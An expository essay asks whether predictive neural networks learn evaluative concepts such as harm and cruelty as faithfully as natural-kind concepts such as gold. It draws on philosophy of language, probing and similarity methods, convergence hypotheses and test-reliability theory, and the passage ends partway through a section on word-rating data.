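# Do predictive models learn evaluative concepts as faithfully as natural-kind concepts?

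## What is being compared, and what counts as learning a concept faithfully

A predictive model is a neural network that learns by guessing missing or upcoming parts of its data, such as the next word of a text or a blanked-out patch of a photograph. Such models are also called self-supervised, because the data supply the right answers without human labels. After training, they can tell birds from bats and kindness from cruelty, though no one taught them either distinction. It is an open question whether they learn the second sort of distinction as well as the first. Bird, gold and cup are categories of things one can see or weigh, whereas people who agree on every physical detail of an event can still disagree about whether it involved harm, cruelty or consent. The question matters in practice because engineers who tell an AI system to avoid harm rely on whatever concept of harm it has learned.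 No known study has tested the two sorts of concept on matched borderline cases, where a small change of fact can change whether the concept applies, so any comparison has to draw on experiments designed for other purposes.

### How a predictor comes by concepts nobody labelled

A language model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

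$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The more confident the model was in the wrong continuation, the larger the loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A perfect predictor would output the true conditional probabilities of the text. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) concludes that real networks approximate the best possible predictor well in many settings, although theory does not yet guarantee it. He writes mainly about networks trained on human labels, but the same reasoning applies if the next token is treated as the label.

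Predictive models learn concepts because concepts help them predict text. If a kettle tips over a child's arm in a story, the words "screamed" and "ambulance" are more likely to follow than if the water had gone into the sink. A network whose internal state differs between "someone got hurt" and "nobody got hurt" will predict better across thousands of stories about burns and falls than a network that treats each story separately. An internal state for birds helps in the same way, because birds go with nests and eggs. But training favours any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not it matches a human concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and he thinks networks probably learn some human concepts along with some that no human uses.

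On his account, a learner who has a concept can tell fairly competently which things it applies to and can do the tasks it serves. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Learning comes in degrees, since the same child may add positive numbers correctly but fail on negative ones.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with more questions, since both patterns occur in its data. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions properly followed and on judgments about which of two replies is better, producing the post-trained model that the public uses. For evaluative concepts, this second stage makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it typically includes a great many explicit verdicts on what is harmful and presumably very few on what is a cup. If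 a post-trained model classifies the same things as harmful that people do, those verdicts may be the reason, so testing what prediction alone teaches requires a base model.

### Gold, birds and cups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Gold is the standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100", a grouping that reflects buyers' budgets.

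In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that "gold" refers to a certain kind of stuff, whatever its looks. People used the word for this stuff before chemists found that it is the element with atomic number 79. If we discovered that a trick of the atmosphere around the mines had made a blue substance look yellow all along, Kripke said, the newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, iron pyrites has the looks by which people first picked out gold, but it is not gold. Hilary Putnam reached much the same view in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He argued that if the samples share a hidden structure, that structure generally determines what belongs to the kind. He allowed for exceptions, since "jade" covers two chemically different minerals and some diseases have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms.

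Few biological categories can be defined by a single property, as elements can by atomic number. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed a looser account, in which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Birds have feathers, have beaks and lay eggs because they inherit these traits from common ancestors, and a bird that lacks one of the usual traits is still a bird. Philosophers dispute whether species are natural kinds, and biologists no longer count reptiles as a natural kind.

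These accounts imply different kinds of boundary between what a concept covers and what it does not. Chlorine atoms have seventeen protons and argon atoms eighteen, and no atom lies in between. Every atom either is or is not a gold atom, even if a lump of metal is hard to identify. A property cluster can have a gradual boundary, and so can an artefact category such as cup, which exists because people drink. Putnam, however, thought that even artefact words behave much like "gold", and argued that we could discover that pencils are organisms. "Physical category" is the safer term for all three, meaning any category of perceivable things, whether or not it is a natural kind.

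### Wrong, cruel and the disputed cases

A concept is evaluative if applying it expresses or depends on a judgment of good or bad. Philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick, terms Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. Wrong is thin because calling an act wrong condemns it but gives almost no description of it, while cruel is thick because calling an act cruel also describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that Williams characterized thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", meaning that when one applies, someone often has a reason to act, and that the facts constrain where it applies.

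Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested whether the condemnation in words like "cruel" belongs to the concept or merely tends to accompany the word. They had 779 English speakers read remarks in which a speaker, for instance, calls someone's behaviour rude but denies saying anything negative about it. Participants rated how far the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 to 9. Thick terms such as "rude" averaged about 6.7. Denying part of a word's literal meaning ("this is a couch, but I am not saying it is a piece of furniture") scored 7.3, and denying something merely hinted at scored about 3. Negative thick terms alone scored about the same as literal meaning. To ordinary speakers, then, the badness of cruelty is very nearly part of what the word means, so a model that learned only the descriptive part would have learned a different concept.

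| Concept | Place on the map | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Natural kind, the clearest case | Atomic number |
| Bird | Natural kind on Boyd's account, contested on stricter ones | Descent and a cluster of traits |
| Cup | Physical category, artefact | Shape and use |
| Wrong | Thin evaluative | A verdict, with little description |
| Cruel | Thick evaluative | Suffering inflicted callously or with relish, and condemnation of it |
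| Harm | Evaluative, with much descriptive content | Whether someone ends up worse off |
| Consent | Disputed | Agreement, given freely and with enough understanding |
| Happiness | Disputed | A state of mind, or that and a good life |

Harm is an evaluative concept because calling someone "worse off" is a judgment about their well-being. A guide by the research project Happiness and Well-Being describes well-being as a kind of value, concerning what benefits or harms a person, and people with different ideas of a good life will count different things as harms. Consent depends on what somebody agreed to, but also on whether they agreed "freely" and knew "enough". Deciding how much pressure or ignorance spoils an agreement seems to take a judgment about how people ought to treat one another. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, report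 that philosophers have reached no consensus on whether legal or emotional concepts are evaluative.

Happiness is the most disputed of these concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the word. In one, happiness is a psychological condition, like depression, and one could sensibly hold that it has no value. In the other, it means a life that goes well, so two people who agree on every fact about Genghis Khan may disagree over whether his life was happy. The philosopher Fred Feldman maintains that only philosophers and people they have influenced use the word in the second sense. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, in *The Good in Happiness*, argue from experiments that ordinary speakers consider both a person's state of mind and whether the person ought to feel that way. The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) reports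 that about two-thirds of people use the word for an emotional state and one-third for well-being. If happiness is a purely psychological concept, even a model's perfect performance on it is not evidence about how well models learn evaluative concepts.

### What experiments put in place of these categories

Researchers who test models seldom choose their items using Kripke's account of natural kinds or Williams's account of evaluative concepts. Most compare concrete nouns with abstract ones, or sensory ratings (how heavy, how loud) with emotional ratings. Neither contrast matches the one between natural-kind and evaluative concepts. "Cup" and "vegetable" are concrete nouns, but they don't name natural kinds, because what counts as a cup or a vegetable depends on human interests. "Recursive" is abstract but purely descriptive. A gap between concrete and abstract words might therefore come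 from abstractness rather than evaluative content.

Emotional ratings have a similar weakness, which Reuter and colleagues illustrate with a sentiment dictionary. Valence is how positive or negative a word or situation feels to people, and sentiment dictionaries, which computational linguists use to score text, give each word a value between −1 and +1. In the dictionary they examined, "sunny" and "honest" both score +0.76, and "moldy" and "rude" both score −0.71. Yet calling a person honest expresses approval, while calling a day sunny only describes something pleasant. A model could reproduce every score in that dictionary without learning this difference. Reuter and colleagues did find a better marker in the way people write. "Truly" and "really" attach far more naturally to evaluative adjectives ("truly honest") than to merely pleasant ones ("truly sunny"). A predictor could therefore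 learn the difference from text, but valence ratings do not test whether it has.

### Three standards of faithfulness

"The model has learned the concept of harm" can mean at least three things, and each has its own kind of experiment.

Learning a concept faithfully may mean that the concept can be read from the network's internal states. As a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers. If $h$ is the list for one sentence, the probe looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for sentences about harm and negative for the rest. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it has not seen. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Use and usability* (2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists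 and computer scientists, identifies use and usability as the theme common to all their notions of representation. A probe by itself tests only usability. Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing or altering that part changes what the network does. The philosopher Harding also requires that the network be capable of misrepresenting, so that a wrong internal state can explain a wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition as unnecessary. The choice of criteria can change the result. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), the networks met several conditions for having concepts but failed those concerning causality.

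Learning a concept faithfully may also mean that the model's concept has the right structure, relating to other concepts as the human one does. The usual method for testing this is representational similarity analysis. Researchers collect human ratings of how alike each pair of items is, compute how alike the model's activations are for the same pairs, and correlate the two lists. A hundred items give 4,950 pairs. The correlation is high if both lists rank the pairs in mostly the same order, for example with stabbing more like scalding than like insulting.

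In the last and most demanding sense, a model has learned a concept faithfully if its boundary for the concept falls where people draw it. To test this, a researcher has to pick cases near the boundary and compare the model's verdict with people's on each one. Where people split evenly, a faithful model should assign equal probability to each verdict.

An invented example shows how a model can do well on a probe and a similarity analysis but still misclassify new cases. Suppose that instead of harm, a model has learned something like "one person's act damages another person's body". A researcher writes a thousand sentences, half about stabbings, scaldings and poisonings, and half about picnics and bus rides. The probe sorts them all correctly. The similarity analysis also goes well, because both people and the model put stabbing near scalding and far from picnics. But when the researcher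 tests other cases, the model classes a surgeon's removal of a willing patient's burst appendix as harm, along with pulling teeth and setting broken bones. It classes a pharmacist's secret withholding of a patient's medicine as harmless, because the pharmacist touches no one.

The earlier tests would not have caught this failure. If ten of the thousand sentences had been about surgery, the probe could have got all ten wrong and still scored 99 percent. If one of the hundred items in the similarity analysis had been an operation, it would have appeared in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 percent. A model could fail on gold in the same way. If it tracked shiny yellow metal, it would do well on rings and coins but fail on pyrite (fool's gold). A fair comparison therefore needs hard cases for both kinds of concept. Unless similar models do better on pyrite, a failure on surgery is not evidence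 that models learn evaluative concepts less faithfully.

### What people call harm, and what harm is

A model's verdicts on borderline cases can be judged against how speakers use a word or against what the word actually refers to. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that no test in Archimedes' day could have distinguished from gold, though modern tests can. Archimedes would have called it gold and, Putnam says, he would have been wrong. A model should repeat his mistake if it is meant to capture ancient Greek usage, but not if it is meant to capture what gold is.

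Harm has the same two targets. For centuries physicians bled feverish patients and called it a benefit. A network trained only on their books might match their use of "harm" exactly and still be wrong about whether bleeding harmed patients. Better medicine exposed that error because it was about effects, but no amount of medical knowledge would settle some other disagreements about harm. The philosopher Richard Kraut describes a man who delights in the love of friends who are only pretending. People can know everything about that man and still disagree about whether the deception, which he never discovers, leaves him worse off. Similarly, some would say the surgeon's incision does no harm, and others that it does real harm that the cure outweighs. Harm has no agreed test like the chemical assay for gold, and some philosophers deny that there is any fact to detect, because they think evaluative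 words express attitudes rather than report how things are.

Nearly all the evidence concerns the first target, what people call harm. Experimenters score models against human labels and ratings. They check the reliability of the ratings by correlating the average ratings that two independent groups of people give the same items. High reliability shows only that people agree, as the physicians did. The training data have the same limit, because a text corpus records what people have called things.

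Competence with a concept is also distinct from being moved by it. Williams held that an anthropologist who wants to predict how a community will use a word like "chaste" must "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*), though she need not live by it. In the same way, a base model may sort cruel acts from kind ones without error and also fluently continue a torturer's monologue, which it needs the concept of cruelty to do well. A chatbot's refusal to help with something cruel is evidence mainly about its post-training. A harder question is whether someone entirely outside a community's values, without even the anthropologist's imaginative sympathy, could learn to apply its evaluative words correctly to new cases, which the philosopher John McDowell argued is impossible.

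## Theoretical reasons to expect a gap, or none

McDowell argues that outsiders who don't share a community's values may be unable to work out what its evaluative concepts apply to. If he is right, a network with no values of its own might never learn which acts are cruel, however well it learns which animals are birds. Other theorists expect a good predictor to learn both kinds of concept, and one argument, which uses gold as its example, suggests that natural-kind concepts are harder to learn.

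### Why different learners should arrive at "tree"

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners, including people, will form much the same concepts if they observe the same world. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), applied the idea to values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He first imagines a model that predicts perfectly but has no concepts, a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about trees, but finding a tree in it requires a further rule, which Wentworth calls the embedding, for picking out the right molecules. So predictive power alone does not guarantee a usable concept.

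Real neural networks do seem to have an internal representation of trees. In many of them, a single neuron or one direction in activation space responds to trees, and this happens across different architectures and datasets. Wentworth's explanation is that most facts about a tree, such as the position of each cell, have no detectable effect at a distance because noise in between drowns them out. An abstraction is a summary of the few facts that do matter far away, and it is natural if it stays much the same whichever distant thing one wants to predict. A simulation that tracks every molecule needs no summaries because it carries every detail forward. A real network doesn't have the capacity to do that, so any network that predicts well should end up with roughly the same summaries.

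For a language model, "far away" can mean later in the text. If a character betrays her brother in chapter two of a novel, the betrayal helps predict chapter twenty, while the exact words of their quarrel mostly do not. A model with limited memory will therefore predict later chapters better if it stores the betrayal rather than the wording.

### From trees to values

Human values seem unlikely to be a natural abstraction, since evolution built them from whatever rules of thumb helped our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that evolution put trees together haphazardly too, yet the concept "tree" still summarizes what we can learn about other trees from one tree. The concept "human" does the same for people, and he thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. In 2020 he gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would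 develop a simple embedding of human values.

The argument makes it hard to deny that a sufficiently good predictor of people must contain, in some form, whatever drives their behaviour. It gives weaker support to the claim that this information takes a simple form. The molecular simulation shows that this second claim does not follow from the first, so it rests on an analogy with trees and on the record of networks that have learned other complicated concepts.

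Wentworth's estimate for the whole path to a well-behaved AI was much lower, about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. On this path, developers would train the predictor further on people's judgments, which are only a noisy stand-in for what people value. If the predictor already had a simple representation of values, using it might be easier than modelling the quirks of the judging process. The judgments would have to be accurate enough to point towards values but too noisy for the system to learn how the developers collected them, and Wentworth conceded that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He put the chance of this step working at 10 to 20 percent. His pessimism was therefore mostly about the further training rather than about whether prediction teaches values.

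He later said that the post had blurred the distinction between the things people care about and "human values". He endorses the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and has put that claim, together with the hypothesis itself, at 85 percent or more. He is agnostic about whether "human values" are a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely candidates, though perhaps only in a world where most of what there is to predict is human minds. His alignment plan, restated in *The Plan* (2025), still includes looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good target.

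The distinction matters for a concept like harm. People care about wounds, medicine, pain and recovery, and a model could have a clean concept of each without having learned how people weigh a wound against a cure. The imaginary model that classed surgery as harm had not learned this weighing. Wentworth's later position thus gives good reason to expect a predictive model to learn the concepts that go into judgments of harm, but much less reason to expect it to learn what people would judge harmful.

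### Any mind, or any mind that studies people

"Values are a natural abstraction" can mean that any intelligent being would arrive at them, as any civilization would presumably arrive at the concept of a sphere. It can also mean that any being that studied humans would arrive at them, just as an alien that dealt with people would soon have a shorthand for the outline of the human body, even though it would never have thought of that shape unprompted.

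An obvious objection to the sphere reading is that a different evolutionary history would have produced different values. Defenders of the reading can reply that some evaluative concepts, such as cooperation, would be useful wherever agents have to live together. This reply covers few concepts, and Wentworth is not very confident in it even for those. For language models, the hypothesis does not depend on the sphere reading, because people wrote nearly everything these models learn from.

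The objection to the outline reading is that there may be no single outline to learn, because people's values differ in detail and can be combined in several ways. One reply is that people use words such as "fair" consistently enough to leave only a few reasonable interpretations. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a forum post inviting rebuttals, adds the argument that values like honour and kindness are so often the subject or subtext of what people write that it is hard to imagine a simpler set of concepts predicting the text as well. On this argument, betrayal, autonomy and fairness are natural concepts, as trees are, for a model that has to predict humans. The post grants that fairness has no exact definition and expects models to learn it about as fuzzily as people do. This can be tested by checking whether a model is unsure about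 the cases on which people are unsure.

Still, failing to imagine an alternative is weak evidence that none exists. A network might represent fairness one way for playgrounds, another for wages and a third for trials, and its predictions would lose little accuracy. The added errors would come only from cases that fall between these settings.

### What people say is good

A good predictor of text will also have concepts of what people *say* is good, probably several, since different groups say different things. These would fit people's statements better than a concept of what is actually good. For example, a concept of what mourners call generous would predict obituaries better than a concept of generosity itself. If developers then train the system on people's statements about values, it may end up using one of these concepts instead of the concept of what is actually good. A reader raised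 this objection with Wentworth, who agreed and said it was why he expected this approach to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

Another reader suggested finding the stand-ins and temporarily removing them before the further training, but without much hope that it would work. A more useful reply is that the objection applies only when the target is what harm really is. In nearly all experiments the target is what people call harm, so the supposed stand-in is the concept wanted, as long as it covers the right group of people.

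Physical categories have the same sort of stand-in, since predicting text also requires tracking what people call gold. But text records corrections more often for physical categories. A story about a dealer who sells pyrite as gold eventually includes the assay result, whereas text from a whole community that calls a cruel custom kind may never include a correction.

### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

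Nearly everyone accepts that if two acts are alike in every non-evaluative respect, then either both are cruel or neither is. McDowell started from this point in his 1981 argument about outsiders, and observed that it leaves open whether cruel acts share anything that a purely descriptive language could express. Philosophers call the idea that they don't "shapelessness". McDowell wrote that seeing why such acts belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term" (here, "cruel"), as quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*. For example, mocking a child's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and telling a dying man that his son never wrote have no movement, injury or form of words in common.

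The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument as follows. If the meaning of "cruel" consisted of a description that picks out exactly the cruel acts, plus a condemnation, someone could learn to sort cruel acts from others by the description alone, without grasping the condemnation. But McDowell's outsider could not tell which new cases the word applies to. So the meaning cannot be divided in this way. The conclusion is meant to exclude even a description that nobody has yet discovered. People used the word "water", for example, before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

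Its success is doubtful. Väyrynen points out that McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against shapelessness and gave no direct argument for it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen found anyone explicitly defending is that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked the idea in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They note how closely moral judgments track descriptive facts. We think it wrong that someone broke a promise, then right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that it also led to many more deaths. Their main argument, as Tsu (2012) reports it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, starts from the fact that people with finite minds learn a word from finitely many examples, yet apply it correctly to new cases. They argue that the best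 explanation is that people have learned to recognize something the cases have in common. This common feature may be enormously complicated, and may consist in having any one of several features, but without it our agreement about new cases would be incredible.

Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies. Jay Garfield objected that a pattern people can learn would have to be short and clear, and nobody has managed to state one even for "game". Jonathan Dancy appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who held that people learn the features of typical examples, and so recognize a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. John Horty's work suggests that having a concept means knowing rules of thumb and their exceptions, such as that birds fly but penguins don't. And a follower of McDowell can say that the cases belong together because of how people who share a way of life respond to them.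 Tsu's example is a grown man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer sees as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they count as pious.

Two of these replies use birds as their example, which makes it hard to derive a gap between evaluative and natural-kind concepts from them. If people learn "bird" from prototypes or rules of thumb, then "cruel" is in no worse a position. Väyrynen argues more generally that shapelessness, if it is real, is not peculiar to evaluation, because words such as "pain" and "belief" may also pick out things with nothing in common that one could state without psychological vocabulary. Cups may be another example, since a paper cup and a silver goblet share little besides what people do with them. If so, one would expect a gap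 between gold, which has a compact physical definition, and nearly everything else, including cups and cruelty.

### A learner raised on evaluative speech

A language model's training data contain the talk of people who share an evaluative outlook, including accusations, apologies, sermons and many arguments about whether something was cruel. The model therefore differs from McDowell's outsider, who has the bare facts but lacks the outlook.

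If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a predictive model should learn evaluative concepts well. Garfield's objection concerns the limits of human minds, and a network with billions of weights can store a pattern far too complex for a person to state. But such a pattern presumably takes more examples and more capacity to learn than a simple one, so one would expect small models to learn the concept of cruelty less well than the concept of gold, and the gap to shrink as models grow.

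If McDowell is right, cruel acts are united by people's responses to them, and text is full of such responses. A network that models the people responding could extend "cruel" to new cases by predicting how they would react, much as Williams's anthropologist does. A network that has only linked the word to things often mentioned with it, such as blood, tears and villains, would fail on cruelty that lacks them, such as a cruel but perfectly polite letter. Shapelessness therefore implies a gap only if prediction cannot give a network the insiders' outlook or a working model of it. McDowell's argument is about people and does not establish that prediction cannot do this.

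A network that matched human verdicts on every new case would not by itself refute shapelessness. One reason is that the sentences it classifies already carry evaluation in words like "sneered" and "poor thing". Another is that the thesis, as Väyrynen states it, denies only that cruel acts have a *real* similarity. A network is a mathematical function from sentences to verdicts, and a function can group things that have no real similarity. Philosophers' stock example is "grue", which applies to things that look green if someone examines them by today and blue if someone examines them later, a rule that a computer could easily apply.

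A sharper test would be to train a model on text without evaluative words or people's reactions, then give it a few labelled examples of cruelty. If it could classify new cases correctly, that would show that cruel acts share a descriptive pattern. If it failed where a model trained on ordinary text succeeded, the pattern would probably be in the reactions. Cleaning the text thoroughly would be difficult, since even "she didn't speak to him again" implies a kind of judgment.

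### The opposite worry about gold

Putnam's work on natural kinds suggests that models could learn physical categories from text less faithfully than evaluative ones. In his best-known thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. People there drink it and call it "water". In 1750 no one on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam held that "water" even then referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there.

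Everything written on Earth up to 1750 would match everything written on Twin Earth letter for letter, so identical training runs on the two sets of text would produce identical predictors. If "water" refers to different liquids in the two networks' outputs, the difference lies in what fills each planet's lakes and in the people whose usage the networks learned, so no probe of the networks could find it.

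Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still meant elms because he relied on people who could. Likewise, most people who write about gold couldn't distinguish it from a good imitation, and they write about things like its colour, its price and wedding rings. A model trained on such text might learn the appearance and reputation of gold but not what makes something gold.

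The worry is weaker for a modern corpus, which includes chemistry textbooks and accounts of forgers' trials that describe the tests experts use to decide what something is. The objects themselves also constrain how people use the words. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) suggests that people may share concrete concepts more closely than abstract ones because a common object anchors them, whereas people learn abstract concepts through differing experience with language. This is only indirect support, because concrete concepts include artifacts such as cups as well as natural kinds such as gold. The remaining worry is whether a model's concept of gold depends more on the small expert part of the corpus or on the large remainder. One could test this with pyrite, or with colloidal gold, which is real gold that looks red.

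McDowell's and Putnam's views together even suggest that models could learn some evaluative concepts more faithfully than natural-kind concepts. If the responses of competent speakers determine what is rude, then a large enough corpus contains what makes things rude, whereas it contains only reports of what makes something gold. Harm falls somewhere in between, since physicians who bled their patients could use the word "harm" competently without recognizing that they were doing harm.

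### Do all good models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to test convergence, proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks favour simple solutions, so large ones should settle on the same simple one.

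They also proved a result for an idealized world made up of separate events. A learner in this world practises telling pairs of events that happened close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity it assigns to events $a$ and $b$ ends up equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If ambulances appear in 0.1% of all scenes but in 5% of scenes with a scalding, the ratio is 50 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is about 3.9. If photographs and sentences recorded every event without loss, the ratios would be the same in both, and a model of images would learn the same structure as a model of text.

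Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real networks using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They looked up each picture's nearest neighbours according to an image model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, and measured the overlap. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that is a lot.

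The overlap in nearest neighbours between vision and language models is well above chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that when each of 1,024 items has ten neighbours, two unrelated representations overlap by about 0.01 on average. They also found that other similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks share nothing, because wider networks get higher scores by chance and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times for 204 pairs of vision and language models, recomputed the scores, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled results. For a standard measure of the items' overall arrangement, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours,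 it stayed near 0.85. As language models become more capable, they agree more with vision models about which items are close to each other, but much less clearly about how far apart items are.

Other work from 2026 also narrows the claim. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflicting results by showing that the measures require different kinds of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained networks resembled one another more (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Some of the resemblance between models therefore comes from their shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. More favourably, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes that different languages and media share the most abstract levels of representation,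 while the levels nearer the surface differ.

None of this work is about values, and its implications for them are mixed. The proof requires pictures and text to carry the same information. A photograph of an incision doesn't show whether the patient agreed to it, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can align only as far as their data overlap. Image models should therefore align less closely with language models on consent than on cups. Two language models both learn from text, so they should match on consent about as closely as their training texts do.

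But models can agree on a concept without learning it faithfully. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics identifies only what occurs with what in the data, not a reality behind the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not settle what the structure represents. If two networks both had a state that responded to gold and pyrite alike, their agreement would not make it a concept of gold. Agreement about a concept's neighbours also does not settle where its boundary falls. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that models converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. This limits them as models of ultimate reality but may help them learn what people mean by "cruel".

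### What each position predicts

Few of these authors had probes or similarity scores in mind, so the predictions below are inferences from their positions. Nearly all the positions are consistent with high probe scores on ordinary cases, so such scores provide little evidence for choosing between them. Their predictions differ most on borderline and unfamiliar cases.

| Position | Probes | Similarity to human judgments | Borderline cases |
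|---|---|---|---|
| Any mind would find human values | Equally good for both sorts of concept, even in image models | Equally high | No gap |
| Any mind that studies people would find them | Equally good in language models, worse for values in image models | High in language models | Model is unsure where people are unsure |
| Only the things people care about are natural abstractions (Wentworth's later view) | Good for pain or injury, uncertain for harm | High for descriptive features, uncertain for verdicts | Errors where people weigh one good against another |
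| The model learns what people say is good | Good | High for the group whose speech it learned | Verdicts match that group's usage, including its mistakes |
| Evaluative concepts are shapeless, and prediction does not supply the outlook | Good on familiar cases, poor on new kinds of cruelty | Lower for evaluative concepts | Evaluative concepts do worse |
| A learnable word has a learnable pattern (Jackson, Pettit and Smith) | Good on new cases too, given enough data | High | Any gap shrinks as models grow |
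| Shapelessness is not special to values (Väyrynen) | Cup and cruel alike | Cup and cruel alike | No gap due to evaluation as such |
| Hidden structure fixes natural kinds (Putnam) | Good on typical gold | High for appearance and use | Natural kinds do worse on lookalikes such as pyrite |
| Models converge on shared neighbours (Gröger and colleagues) | No clear prediction | Models agree with one another on near neighbours, less on distances | No prediction |

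## Human agreement as the upper limit on any score

Most of the predictions in that table concern how closely a model's judgments match people's, but people also disagree with one another. Suppose a model rates how cruel various acts are, and its ratings correlate at 0.6 with the average ratings of one group of people. That is a poor result if a second group's averages correlate at 0.95 with the first group's, and an excellent one if they correlate at only 0.4. A researcher comparing evaluative concepts with physical ones therefore needs to know how well people agree about each.

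### The square root of reliability

The limit on a model's score depends on the reliability of the ratings, that is, on how well two groups' averages correlate. Classical test theory, psychologists' standard account of measurement error, treats a group's average rating $X$ of an item as a sum:

$$X = T + E$$

$T$ is the average that an endless supply of raters would give, and $E$ is noise that depends on which people took part and how they answered that day. The theory assumes that the noise is unrelated to $T$ and that one group's noise is unrelated to the other's. The two groups' averages then vary together only through $T$, so the reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variance that $T$ contributes:

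$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

A perfect model would output $T$ itself. Its correlation with the group's averages would be

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

The limit is $\sqrt{\rho}$, the square root of the reliability, which is higher than the reliability itself. When two groups of people are compared, both sets of ratings contain noise. A perfect model adds no noise of its own, so it matches one group's ratings better than a second group would. Noise in the ratings lowers an imperfect model's score by the same factor. A model that would correlate at 0.8 with $T$ will correlate at $0.8\sqrt{\rho}$ with the ratings, so dividing its score by $\sqrt{\rho}$ recovers the 0.8. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. If the model's own answers vary from run to run, that variation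 lowers its score further.

The limit depends on the size of the group as well as on the concept, because noise averages out as more people take part. If two single raters correlate at $\rho_1$, the averages of $N$ raters have a reliability of

$$\rho_N = \frac{N\rho_1}{1+(N-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A low limit may therefore mean only that the researchers asked too few people.

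### Feelings and shapes

Word ratings from Troche, Crutch and Reilly (2017) show how much the correction can matter. In *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness*, 328 Americans rated 750 English nouns on 14 dimensions, from 1 to 7. For visual form, they rated how strongly they related a word to shapes and textures they could see. For polarity, they rated the statement "I relate this word to positive or negative feelings in myself". Polarity, which is only a rough stand-in for evaluation, here means the strength of a feeling, whether good or bad, so "love" and "grief" can both score high.

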